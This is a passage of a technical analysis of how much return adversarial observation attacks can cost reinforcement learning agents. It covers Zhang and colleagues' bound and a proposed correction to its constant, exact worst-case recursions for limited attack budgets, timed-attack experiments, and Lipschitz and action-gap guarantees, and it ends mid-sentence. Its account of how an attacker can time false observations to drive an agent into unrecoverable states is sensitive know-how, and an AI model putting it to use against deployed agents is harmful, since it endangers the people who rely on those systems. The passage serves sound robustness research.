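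Total variation distance is a poor measure of mistakes when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. If a deterministic policy steers 10.1 degrees instead of 10, the distance is 1, the same as for a turn into the wall, so the bound is vacuous. We can measure the size of the steering error instead, but small errors may then grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some systems the expected distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at least 17/16 per step until it reaches a cap. At that rate, a small enough initial deviation would grow by a factor of about 430 in 100 steps.

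### Zhang and colleagues' theorem

For observation attacks, Zhang and colleagues proved a bound with an infinite horizon and a discount below 1. It is Theorem 5 in their paper:

max_s { V(s) − V^ν*(s) } ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ∈B(s)} D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

α = 2·[ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ]·max|R|

Here ν* is the worst-case attacker, D_TV is the total variation distance and max|R| is the largest absolute reward. The left side is the largest value gap from any starting state. The right side contains the largest change in action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state. The sum of all the discounts, 1/(1−γ), has a role similar to that of H. It is 100 for γ = 0.99, and the bound contains its square instead of H².

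The proof uses a theorem from Achiam and colleagues' *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that bounds the difference in return between any two policies. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the clean and attacked policies and obtain a bound with two terms.

One term accounts for the immediate rewards. In a state the clean agent visits, the attacked policy chooses actions with different probabilities and may earn less at that step. The absolute changes in probability sum to twice the total variation distance, so the loss in immediate reward is at most 2·max|R| times that distance.

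The other term accounts for the different states a policy visits when it acts differently. Achiam and colleagues showed that the average distance between the two policies limits this shift. The resulting loss is at most 2γ/(1−γ)²·max|R| times that distance. Adding the two terms gives α.

For γ = 0.99, α is 19,802·max|R|. The return always lies between −100·max|R| and 100·max|R|, so no attack can cause a gap larger than 200·max|R|. The bound is therefore vacuous once the distance exceeds 200/19,802, or about 0.0101, which happens if an attacker can change the agent's action probabilities by slightly more than 1% in a single state.

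For a deterministic policy, the bound is useless if the attacker can change the action in at least one state, and otherwise there is no loss to bound. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a small shift of d in the average action gives a total variation distance of about 0.4·d/σ. (Zhang and colleagues' formula for this case gives twice as much because it omits the factor of ½ in the total variation distance.) The distance stays below 0.0101 only if the attacker can shift the average action by at most about 2.5% of σ.

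In their three-state example, with γ = 0.99 and rewards of 0 or 1, the attack reduces the return from 100 to 0, while the theorem allows a loss of 19,802. The bound is this loose partly because it measures rewards by max|R|. Adding a constant to every reward changes max|R| but not the loss, so the difference between the largest and smallest reward is a better measure. With that measure and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is the distance multiplied by 1/(1−γ)² = 10,000 for an infinite horizon, or by 2,679 for a horizon of 100 steps. These bounds still exceed the largest possible loss for distances above 0.01 and 0.024 respectively.

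### A check of the constant

The constant α appears to be slightly too small. The check below is this report's own calculation, not a published correction, and other versions of the paper may have a different constant.

In an example with γ = 0.5, a car earns 1 at every step it stays on the road. Without an attack, it never swerves. A false observation makes it swerve with probability 0.01, and if it swerves, it earns −1 at that step and every later one, whatever it does. The largest total variation distance is 0.01, and max|R| is 1.

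The clean value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and a swerve is worth −2. If the attacker shows the false observation at every step, the value W of a car on the road satisfies

W = 0.99·( 1 + 0.5·W ) + 0.01·(−2)

This gives W = 0.97/0.505 ≈ 1.9208, so the gap is about 0.0792. But for γ = 0.5 the printed α is 2 × (1 + 0.5/0.25) = 6, so the theorem would limit the gap to 0.06. The loss over the first four steps is already 0.0646, so the infinite horizon doesn't cause the violation.

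The mistake seems to be in the term for immediate rewards. The proof averages over the visited states with weights of (1−γ)γ^t, so the average needs the factor 1/(1−γ) to become a total, as in the performance difference lemma. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) states the lemma with this factor, and *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) has a similar factor in front of both terms of a related bound. In Zhang and colleagues' proof, the term for immediate rewards lacks it. With the factor restored, the constant becomes

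2·max|R|/(1−γ) + 2γ·max|R|/(1−γ)² = 2·max|R|/(1−γ)²

In the example, the constant is 8, which gives a bound of 0.08, just above the true gap of 0.0792. Multiplying distance by range gives the same constant directly, because no Q-range exceeds 2·max|R|/(1−γ) and the discounts sum to 1/(1−γ). As the probability of a swerve in the example approaches 0, the ratio of the gap to the bound approaches 1, so no smaller constant would work.

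The printed α is the corrected constant times 1 − γ + γ². The relative error is largest at γ = 0.5, where the printed α is a quarter too small. At a more typical discount of γ = 0.99, the correction raises the constant from 19,802·max|R| to 20,000·max|R| and lowers the distance at which the bound becomes vacuous from 0.0101 to 0.01.

Even after the correction, the theorem implies that the loss is small if no allowed false observation changes the action probabilities much. This is why Zhang and colleagues train agents with a penalty on such changes. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also relies on a bound of this kind, with an unspecified constant. Its defence rounds each coordinate of the observation to one of a few learned values, so a false observation often becomes the same input as the true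 one. The argument for this defence does not depend on the value of the constant.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) repeats the printed α. It proves that deleting weights from an agent's network can't increase a certain upper bound on the damage from an attack. Its numerical bounds need the corrected constant, but the comparison of the bound before and after deletion doesn't depend on it.

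### Averaging over visited states

The theorem uses the largest distance in any state, including states that the agent almost never visits. Pedley and colleagues call such worst-case bounds overly pessimistic and use an average over the states that the clean agent visits instead. Zhang and colleagues have this average in the middle of their proof, but then replace it with the maximum. (The car with γ = 0.5 is a counterexample to the averaged version with the printed α too, since the clean car is always on the road and the average distance is also 0.01.)

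For a finite horizon, one can derive an averaged bound from the mirror form of the identity, which uses the states of clean runs. Let d(s) be the largest total variation distance that the attacker can cause in state s. With γ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the Q-values of an agent that stays under attack also differ by at most H − t, so

value gap ≤ Σ_t (H−t)·E^π[ d(s_t) ]

Suppose that at each of 100 steps the clean car has a 5% chance of being in a narrow passage. The attacker can cause a distance of 0.2 there and can't affect the car anywhere else. The maximum distance is 0.2, so the bound is 0.2 × 5,050 = 1,010, ten times the largest possible return. The average distance is 0.01 at every step, so the averaged bound is 50.5.

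Calculating the averaged bound requires recordings of clean runs and d(s) in the recorded states, but not the transition probabilities or attacked runs. Finding d(s) can be hard when the policy is a neural network, because a search for the worst false observation may miss it and give a value too low for a valid bound. The recordings must also come from the conditions in which the agent will work, because a car trained on wide roads may spend far more than 5% of its time in narrow passages elsewhere.

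*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), a paper on training agents under safety limits, also gives a finite-horizon bound that averages the distance over the states the old policy visits. Such averages are popular in training because runs of the old policy are already available, while *ACPO* (2023) points out that runs of the new policy are not.

The averaged bound still contains H − t, so it gives the same 50.5 whether the car can recover or not. To take recovery into account, one has to replace H − t with actual Q-ranges. The identity allows this with the clean agent's Q-ranges:

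value gap ≤ E^ν[ Σ_t γ^t · d(s_t) · Q-range_t(s_t) ]

This gives 37.2 for 100 steps on the ditch road and 1 on the pothole road, and both values are exact. But E^ν is an average over attacked runs, so running one attack gives the average only for that attack. A stronger attacker may lead the car into narrow passages and keep it there.

A model of the environment lets us simulate the attacked runs, but errors in the model then add to the bound. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (Ahn, Shim and Lee, 2024) addresses this problem for learners that can't try out their policies. Its bound averages the distance between the learner's and expert's policies over the states the learner would visit in an estimated model. The bound has a separate term for the difference between the estimated and true transition probabilities, which also grows with the square of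 1/(1−γ).

Combining states from clean recordings with the clean agent's Q-ranges also fails to give a valid bound here, because the result can be smaller than the real gap. In the example where the attacker lures the agent from the safe route onto the bridge, the distance and the Q-range are both 1 at the fork, so the sum over clean states is 1. The real gap is 5, but the sum leaves out the bridge because no clean recording contains it.

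## What can an attack on only a few steps cost?

A single false observation can make an agent lose all the reward it would have received, if it triggers an action from which the agent can't recover. Several false observations can also reduce the return far more together than each would alone, because one that is harmless by itself may lead the agent to a state where the next one is disastrous.

### From one attacked step to several

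Let K be the set of steps at which the attacker falsifies the observation, and let k be the number of steps in it. At every other step the one-step loss is 0, so only the attacked steps remain in the identity:

value gap = E^ν[ Σ_{t∈K} γ^t · L_t ]

where L_t is the one-step loss in the state the attacked agent has reached. Suppose the attacker strikes only once, at step t, and makes the agent take action a'. The run is clean up to that point, so the gap is

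γ^t·[ V_t(s) − Q_t(s,a') ]

averaged over the states s that the clean agent reaches at step t. Anyone who has recordings of clean runs and the true Q-values can therefore work out what any single attack would cost.

This doesn't work for two attacks, because the agent may meet the second one in a state that no clean run contains. To get an upper bound without knowing that state, we can take the worst state for each attacked step:

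value gap ≤ Σ_{t∈K} γ^t · max_s [ d(s)·Q-range_t(s) ]

Here d(s) is again the largest total variation distance that the attacker can cause in state s. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, γ = 1 and d(s) never exceeds δ, the bound is largest when all the attacks come at the start, and it is then

δ·[ kH − k(k−1)/2 ]

For H = 100, δ = 0.01 and five attacks, this gives a bound of 4.9, compared with 50.5 for an attack on every step. With a fixed number of attacks, the bound grows linearly with the horizon. With attacks on a fixed share of the steps, it grows quadratically again and depends heavily on when the attacks occur. Attacks on the first 25 of 100 steps can reduce the return by at most 22.0, compared with 3.25 for attacks on the last 25.

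These figures depend on δ being small. For a deterministic policy, δ is often 1, so the bound on the loss from a single attack at step 0 is the whole return of 100. The car on the ditch road can lose that much. A better guarantee is possible only for agents that recover from attacks. If no Q-range exceeds q, then k attacks reduce the return by at most kq, however long the run is.

### A road beside a ledge

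Suppose a car drives on a wide road for H = 10 steps with γ = 1, and the attacker can make it take any of its three actions. "Forward" earns 1. "Brake" earns 0 for that step and has no later effect. "Turn" earns 1 but takes the car onto a ledge that runs beside the road to the end. On the ledge, "forward" still earns 1 per step, but any other action makes the car fall, after which it earns nothing. The clean policy always goes forward.

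With no attack, the car earns 10. At any step on the wide road, braking has a one-step loss of 1 and turning has a one-step loss of 0, because a car that sees true observations from then on is just as well off on the ledge. Now compare three attacks:

| Attack | Return | Value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Turn at step 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brake at step 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Turn at step 0, then any error at step 1 | 1 | 9 |

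Along the clean run, attacking any one step causes a loss of at most 1. The two largest losses add up to 2, and an attacker who picks steps and actions this way does cause a loss of 2, by making the agent brake twice. But the worst case is a loss of 9. With a horizon of H steps it is H − 1, so the sum can be too small by an amount that grows without limit as H increases. On the three-step road, the sum was too large. A sum of separate losses along the clean run is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss that several attacks can cause.

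The upper bound from the previous section still holds here. The Q-range is 1 at the start, and the largest Q-range at step 1 is 9, on the ledge, so the bound for attacks at steps 0 and 1 is 1 + 9 = 10. But using this bound requires knowing that the ledge exists.

The example also shows that a common shortcut can fail. The shortcut chooses the most harmful single attack first, then adds the most harmful second one. Here the most harmful single attack is a brake, which causes a loss of 1. A second attack raises the worst-case loss by 8, to 9, but reaching 9 requires using both attacks for the turn and the fall, so an attacker who starts with a brake can't reach it.

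### The exact worst case

To find the worst case exactly, we can work backwards from the last step and keep track of how many attacks remain. Let W_t(s,k) be the lowest expected return that an attacker can force from step t onwards, when the true state is s and k attacks are left. After the last step it is 0, and with no attacks left it is the clean value, so W_t(s,0) = V_t(s). Write

X_t(s,a,j) = E[ r_t + γ·W_{t+1}(s_{t+1},j) | s_t = s, a_t = a ]

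for the expected return after action a if j attacks then remain. The attacker either waits and keeps all k attacks, or shows the most harmful allowed observation and has k − 1 left:

W_t(s,k) = min{ Σ_a π(a|s)·X_t(s,a,k), min_{ŝ∈B(s)} Σ_a π(a|ŝ)·X_t(s,a,k−1) }

The largest value gap that k attacks can cause is V_0(s_0) − W_0(s_0,k).

On the ledge, one attack is enough to reduce the remaining return to 0. On the wide road with one attack left, the best the attacker can do is to make the car brake once. With two left and many steps to go, turning gives a return of 1 for that step and 0 from the ledge, while braking gives 0 for that step and leaves a car that loses only one more reward. The recursion produces these values:

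| Steps left | Road, no attacks left | Road, 1 left | Road, 2 left | Ledge, 1 or 2 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

With two steps left, the attacker does more damage by making the car brake twice than by using the ledge. With three steps left, both plans leave the car with a total reward of 1, and with four or more, the ledge does more damage. Over ten steps, a third attack doesn't increase the loss of 9. To take the last reward as well, the attacker would have to make the car brake at all ten steps.

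This way of counting comes from robust control, where the agent plans against an environment that may differ from its model. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) lets the rewards and transition probabilities deviate from their normal values at only a limited number of steps, and solves this problem by adding the remaining budget to the state. It also considers a version that discounts later deviations, where the remaining budget is no longer a whole number and has to be rounded to a grid. Kumar and colleagues' total budget, which limits the combined size of all perturbations, would raise the same difficulty.

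*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives similar equations and points out that each side needs to remember only the current state and the number of deviations so far. An agent that plans for such an environment may act differently in the same state depending on how many deviations have already happened. A trained agent with a fixed policy can't do this, even if it has just been attacked several times.

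The recursion assumes that the attacker chooses when to attack during the run. This can matter if the environment is random. Suppose a dangerous passage comes at step 3 or step 7 with equal probability, and a false observation reduces the return by 6 there and has no effect elsewhere. An attacker who can attack only once causes an expected loss of 3 if they must choose the step in advance, but a loss of 6 if they can wait until they see the passage.

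### When one can compute it

McMahan and colleagues proved that the best attack on a fixed policy can be found by solving a Markov decision process in which the attacker chooses the actions. These actions are the allowed false observations, and if the attacker only wants to do damage, its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any standard method for solving Markov decision processes then finds the worst-case attack. If the numbers of states, observations and actions are finite, the computing time is polynomial in the size of the model. An attacker who doesn't know the environment can learn the attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

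Their construction doesn't keep track of the number of attacks, but adding the number of attacks left to the state multiplies the number of states by only k + 1. For 1,000 states, 100 steps and up to five attacks, the recursion computes 600,000 values. A search over every set of five steps out of 100 would have to try about 75 million sets, and would also have to choose the false observations for each one. Lin and colleagues wrote the timing problem as a search over sets of steps, found that it grew exponentially with the length of the episode, and used a rule of thumb instead. The recursion avoids this growth, but it needs a list of all the states.

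McMahan and colleagues tested their method on a small grid of 10 × 10 cells, where the agent earns 1 for each step it spends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The horizon is 20 steps. They allowed attacks only in two unguarded corners of the grid, but did not limit the number of attacks. The clean policy earns 3 without an attack, but its path goes through one of those corners, where the worst-case observation attack leads the agent into lava and lowers the return to −100. A different policy also earns 3 and passes between the two corners, where the attacker cannot alter its observations.

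That policy came from planning against attacks, but even finding a nearly optimal defence against observation attacks is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in general unless P = NP.

An Atari game has too many states to list, and finding the smallest value over B(s) requires searching a huge set of images and checking the agent's response to each. One can still train an attacker on the planning problem. The loss it causes is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because a better attacker might exist.

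### Does a larger variance of Q-values mean a larger loss?

Since the exact calculation is usually infeasible, researchers have looked for simpler signs that a step is worth attacking. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) proposed the variance of the Q-values in a state, which measures their spread around the mean. They claim in Corollary 3 that, of two single-step attacks, the one on the state with the larger variance leaves the agent with an equal or lower return.

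The proof begins with the one-step formula. Let ℓ_m be the one-step loss from an attack at step m and ℓ_n the loss from an attack at a later step n. The attack at m does more damage if

ℓ_m > γ^(n−m)·ℓ_n

This is correct. Xiao and colleagues then suppose the variance is larger at m, assume the Q-range is larger there too, and conclude that ℓ_m > ℓ_n. The assumption about ranges appears in the proof but not in the corollary. Even with it, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the attacker may be unable to induce the worst action.

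The following examples use γ = 1 and a clean policy that takes the best action:

| Q-values | Variance | Q-range | What the attacker can induce | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 30.3 | 10 | Only the second action | 1 |
| 5, 2, 2 | 3 | 3 | Any action | 3 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 25 | 10 | Any action | 10 |
| 9, 9, 0 | 27 | 9 | Any action | 9 |

The state with Q-values 10, 9 and 0 has a larger variance and a larger range than the state with 5, 2 and 2, but the attacker gains less by attacking it. Variance can also be a poor guide to the loss when the attacker can induce any action. In the other two rows, the state with 9, 9 and 0 has a larger variance than the state with 10, 5 and 0 but a smaller loss.

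Discounting causes a further problem if the state with the larger variance comes later. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 10 that occurs 100 steps later counts for only 3.7, so an immediate loss of 4 is worse. In their proof, Xiao and colleagues require the steps to be close together or the later loss to be large enough, but this condition is also missing from the corollary.

A weaker claim is true. If the clean policy takes the best action and the attacker can induce the worst one, the loss equals the Q-range. Of two such states, attacking the one with the larger Q-range causes the larger loss, provided that state comes no later than the other or there is no discounting. The Q-range is therefore a better guide than the variance, but only for a single attack. On the wide road beside the ledge, the Q-range is 1 and the variance is 1/3 at every step, so the loss of 9 can't be predicted from either.

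Xiao and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. From the opening frames of a run, they selected the 20% with the largest variance of Q-values, computed one perturbation from those frames, and added it to every later frame. This lowered the reward more than a perturbation computed from the 20% with the smallest variance. Because both attacks perturbed every later frame, the experiments don't settle how much an attack on only a few steps can reduce return.

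This is evidence that high-variance frames are useful for designing a perturbation, but not about which steps to attack, because in both cases the attacker altered every frame after the opening ones. The best number of opening frames also differed between games. Ten were enough in Pong, but in the driving game Enduro, using 160 gave a stronger attack than using 10 or 60.

### Timed attacks in experiments

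Lin and colleagues ran the best-known test of timing in 2017. Their attacker attacks only when the agent has a strong preference among actions, measured as the probability of its most likely action minus that of its least likely one. For agents that compute Q-values instead of probabilities, they first convert the Q-values to probabilities with the softmax function. On average over five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

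Attacking a quarter of the steps in a 1,000-step episode still means 250 false observations, so the result is little evidence about an attacker who has only two or three. It does fit the theory, since steps with a small Q-range can contribute little to the loss. However, a strong preference does not imply a large Q-range. A deterministic policy always has a preference of 1, even when all actions are equally good. The softmax version has a similar weakness, because it barely changes once the differences in Q-value are large. For two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the preference is 0.46. It is almost exactly 1 whether they differ by 10 or by 50, although choosing the worse action loses five times as much expected return when the difference is 50.

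Lin and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can steer an agent to a chosen state, as the attacker on the ledge road must. They let the agent act at random for some number of steps, recorded where it ended up, and then tried to lead it there with false observations. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It was less successful in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the future hard to predict. The experiment shows that an attacker can lure an agent to a chosen state, but it doesn't show that a few false observations are enough to lead the agent into danger, because the attacker falsified observations throughout and the targets were not chosen to be dangerous.

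*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three timed attacks with FGSM, a standard method applied here at every step. "Skip" attacks when a value estimate passes a threshold, "S-T" uses the rule of Lin and colleagues, and "EDGE" is designed to identify the steps that matter most for the final result. The table gives average scores over ten runs. DQN and PPO are two common training algorithms, and "adversarially trained" agents were trained on false observations.

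| Agent | No attack | FGSM, every step | Skip | S-T | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, DQN, attacker knows the network | 355.8 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 57.7 | 43.3 |
| Breakout, DQN, attacker uses a substitute network | 355.8 | 118.3 | 88.5 | 68.3 | 56.9 |
| Pong, adversarially trained DQN | 17.9 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Pong, adversarially trained PPO | 21.0 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 20.1 | −3.0 |

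When the attacker knew the Breakout agent's network, the timed attacks removed between 84% and 91% of the score, and FGSM removed 90%. S-T and EDGE were weaker than FGSM, but Skip was about as strong. Skip left a slightly lower score than FGSM for three of the four Breakout agents tested, but the differences were smaller than the spread between runs. He and colleagues write that the timed attacks were weaker than FGSM because critical states are hard to find, which doesn't fit their results for Skip.

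With a substitute network, all three timed attacks did more damage than the attack on every step. This would be impossible if FGSM had been a worst-case attack, because an attacker who can perturb every step can also leave some unchanged. FGSM's false observations must therefore have been far from the most harmful ones, and some may even have helped the agent. EDGE also computes each perturbation with a different, more thorough method. Its lead, which is largest against the adversarially trained agents, may come more from this method than from its timing. Isolating the effect of timing would require giving every attacker the same perturbation method and the same number of attacks.

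Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, fix the number of attacks and track how many are left, as the recursion does. They attack a cooperating team's actions directly instead of its observations. The attacker first targets one agent, then over the next few steps targets the teammates most likely to help it. To choose when to attack, the attacker uses a learned model to predict how the game would continue under attack, and favours moments when the total predicted drop in Q-value over all the attacked steps is large.

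This criterion is closer to the identity than a preference or a variance is, because it sums the losses in the states the team would reach under attack. But Lee and colleagues' attacker picks the action with the lowest Q-value at each attacked step. On the wide road that action is "brake", so with two attacks the attacker would cause a loss of 2 and never try the turn that leads to the ledge.

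## When does a small perturbation guarantee a small loss?

A small perturbation guarantees a small loss per step if the agent picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value, and if those estimates are accurate and change only gradually with the observation. The attacker can then only make the agent choose an action that is almost as good as the best one. But over many steps, these small losses can add up to a large one.

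### From perturbation size to lost return

For a deterministic agent, a small ε does not by itself tighten the earlier bounds, because δ is 1 as soon as one allowed observation changes the action.

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. If a network's estimate Q̂_t(s,a) has a Lipschitz constant of 5 per metre for every action, moving the position reading by 1 cm changes each estimate by at most 0.05.

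Suppose also that the agent is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest estimate. Let a be its action on the true observation s, and a' its action on a false observation ŝ within ε of s. Then

Q̂_t(s,a') ≥ Q̂_t(ŝ,a') − Lε ≥ Q̂_t(ŝ,a) − Lε ≥ Q̂_t(s,a) − 2Lε

The first and last steps use the Lipschitz constant. The middle step holds because a' has the highest estimate on ŝ. If every estimate on a true observation is within η of the true clean Q-value, then switching from estimates to true values adds at most η for each of the two actions:

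one-step loss = Q_t(s,a) − Q_t(s,a') ≤ 2Lε + 2η

By the identity, the value gap is at most the discounted sum of these losses over the set K of attacked steps:

value gap ≤ (2Lε + 2η)·Σ_{t∈K} γ^t

With L = 5, ε = 0.01, η = 0 and γ = 1, each false observation reduces return by at most 0.1. An attack on five steps therefore reduces it by at most 0.5, and an attack on all H = 100 steps by at most 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the distance-times-range bound for a deterministic agent attacked on all 100 steps is 5,050, so 10 is a large improvement. But the smaller bound depends heavily on accuracy. It doubles to 20 with η = 0.05 and reaches 100, the largest possible return, with η = 0.45.

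The proof needs accurate Q-value estimates only on true observations. This is useful for video games because most frames with altered pixels could never occur in the game, as Sun and Zheng (2024) point out in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. Those frames therefore have no true Q-values to compare the estimates with.

The 2η term comes from an older result about agents that are not under attack. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) slightly improved a bound by Bertsekas, showing that if an agent's estimates are within η of the optimal Q-values, acting greedily on them loses at most 2η/(1−γ) compared with the optimal policy. The same argument covers attacks, because a greedy agent that observes ŝ acts like one that observes s with estimates that are off by up to Lε more. The infinite-horizon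 bound is therefore 2(Lε+η)/(1−γ), which is again 10 for γ = 0.99 in the example.

Singh and Yee also warn that an agent may fail at the task even when its discounted loss is small. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, an agent that never gets there loses only 0.005.

### Close decisions are easy to change and cheap to get wrong

Suppose a car is about to pass an obstacle and is x metres to the right of the obstacle's centre. Passing on the right gives a return of 10 + 5x, and passing on the left gives 10 − 5x. At x = 0.005, the returns differ by 0.05, and a position reading that is wrong by slightly more than 5 mm makes the car choose the worse side. At x = 0.5, the worse side returns 5 less, but the reading has to be wrong by more than half a metre to make the car choose it.

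The action gap is the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. If a network's two highest estimates differ by more than 2Lε, no allowed false observation changes the greedy action. If they differ by less, the action may change, but only to one whose true Q-value is within 2Lε + 2η of the original action's. This bound holds even in a state where some other action would lose all the remaining reward.

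*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) describes the same effect for errors in learning. Noise in the estimates hurts a greedy agent mainly when it is about the same size as the action gap and neither is small, and it does little harm when the gap is much larger or much smaller than the noise. In an observation attack, Lε corresponds to the noise.

An agent's total loss therefore depends on how often it faces close decisions. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that the probability of a positive gap no larger than x is at most c·x^ζ, where a larger ζ means that small gaps are rarer. For processes with two actions, he proves that the loss from acting greedily is then at most of order e^(1+ζ), where e is the largest error in the estimates, whereas Singh and Yee's bound is of order e. At the rates Farahmand reports for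 a simulated random walk along 500 states, the loss shrinks tenfold in about 24 rounds of computation, and the error in about 45.

The same reasoning can reduce the bound for attacks. If c = 1 and ζ = 1, at most 10% of the states have a positive gap of 0.1 or less. An agent that meets such states 10% of the time and loses at most 0.1 in each would lose at most 1 over 100 steps, instead of 10. But an attacker may steer the agent towards states with small gaps. Farahmand's theorem accounts for such shifts with a factor that compares how often different policies visit each state, but this factor can be infinite.

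*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents changes to the learning rule that widen an agent's action gaps without changing which policy is best, and reports much better performance from greedy agents with approximate values. Wider gaps protect the agent against an attacker only if they grow relative to L, the slope of the estimates. Multiplying every estimate by ten makes each gap ten times as wide, but it also makes L ten times as large, so the same perturbations change the action.

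### Steep slopes, hidden errors and long horizons

A greedy agent can lose a lot of return to small perturbations only if its network is steep or inaccurate, or if many steps are attacked. The environment can make a steep or inaccurate network unavoidable. If the true Q-value of steering left drops by 10 at the edge of a cliff, a network with continuous estimates must be wrong by at least 5 somewhere near the edge, so 2η is at least 10. A network that reproduces the drop exactly has no finite Lipschitz constant.

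L can also grow with the horizon. Suppose two cars that start one metre apart can differ in reward by 0.05 at every remaining step. The Q-values at step t can then have a slope of 0.05·(H−t) per metre. With accurate estimates and ε = 0.01, the bound is 5.05 for 100 steps and 20.1 for 200. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound, and an analysis that treats L as fixed would miss this quadratic growth.

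A small average error in the Q-function does not guarantee a small loss under attack. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) construct a process in which a Q-function can have an arbitrarily small average error and choose correctly in almost every state, yet almost every state has a false observation within ε that leads to a worse action. For example, the wrong estimates could lie in thin bands spaced less than ε apart. An agent that isn't under attack rarely lands in a band, but an attacker can always move the observation into one. If the largest error is small, the vulnerable states in their example are confined to a narrow zone where the true best action changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary deep Q-learning leaves agents vulnerable because it reduces a kind of average error.

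*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) gives a bound that does use averages, weighting the error in each state by how often the greedy agent reaches that state, or would reach it by taking one optimal action along the way. For an agent under attack, the weights would have to come from attacked runs, and recordings of clean runs may miss the bands entirely.

We can't measure η directly without the true Q-values, so Singh and Yee suggest bounding it by the largest expected Bellman residual divided by 1−γ. With γ = 0.99, a largest residual of 0.01, even if only one state reaches it, gives a bound of 1 on η and 200 on the loss. This loss bound is uninformative when rewards are between 0 and 1, because the agent can't lose more than 100 anyway.

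Sun and Zheng derive a guarantee from the smoothness of the environment rather than the network. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz, and study a cautious agent that picks the action with the best worst-case value over all the states its observation could have come from. Its eventual loss relative to the best clean policy is at most (1+γ)/(1−γ)² times a term proportional to ε. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, this bound is 394 even if the transition probabilities don't depend on the state. The loss therefore vanishes as ε goes to zero, but the bound is vacuous for most practical values.

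### Agents that choose their actions at random

Many agents draw actions from a distribution that changes smoothly with the observation. Liu, Guo and colleagues give bounds for such agents in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They assume that the total variation distance between the action distributions on two observations is at most L times the distance between the observations. L now limits the slope of the policy, in probability per unit of observation, rather than the slope of a Q-function.

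Their bounds concern costs over an infinite horizon with γ below 1. If the attacker falsifies one observation in state s, then

increase in expected cost ≤ 2Lε·( p_s·C + γ·C/(1−γ) )

C is the largest cost per step. The factor 2Lε bounds the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. p_s is the highest probability that any action leads directly to a costly state, so p_s·C bounds the expected immediate cost. The last term bounds the total of all later costs.

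A similar bound holds for lost reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 1 and p_s is the highest probability of entering a state that pays a reward, distance times range gives

one-step loss ≤ Lε·( p_s + H − t − 1 )

The factor of 2 is unnecessary here and in the bound on costs, because any probability that some actions lose goes to others.

For an attack on every step, Liu and colleagues assume that the policy has the same Lipschitz constant everywhere and that its clean expected cost is at most κ. They prove that

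attacked cost ≤ κ + 2LεC·( 1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)² )·( max_s p_s + γ/(1−γ) )

The last bracket, multiplied by 2LεC, is the largest increase from one false observation in any state. The term 1/(1−γ) sums this increase over all steps. The term with (1−γ)² accounts for the different states that the attacked agent reaches. It comes from the theorem by Achiam and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues also used.

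This last correction isn't needed. The performance difference lemma averages the one-step increases over the attacked agent's own states, and the largest increase in any state already covers them. Without the correction and the factor of 2, the bound on the added cost is

LεC/(1−γ)·( max_s p_s + γ/(1−γ) )

With γ = 0.99, Lε = 0.01 and C and max_s p_s both equal to 1, the original formula allows an added cost of 992. The shorter one allows 100, which is the most any agent can incur. Liu and colleagues call their bound tight because it goes to 0 when either ε or L does, but in this example it is about ten times too large. They also conclude from the p_s term that a safe agent should keep its distance from unsafe states. This is sensible, but reducing p_s from 1 to 0 here lowers the bound by only 1%.

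With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 1, the whole-episode bound for H steps is Lε·H(H+1)/2, which follows from the distance-times-range result with δ = Lε. It grows quadratically because a smooth policy may still move probability towards a disastrous action, whereas an accurate greedy agent can't choose one. The smooth-policy bound doesn't require Q-value estimates, so it applies to agents that have none. It doesn't apply to greedy agents that ever change their action, because their action probabilities jump between 0 and 1.

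### Training an agent to change its actions less

Zhang and colleagues' penalty on policy changes tends to make these bounds smaller. Pedley and colleagues add it to the ordinary training loss in this form:

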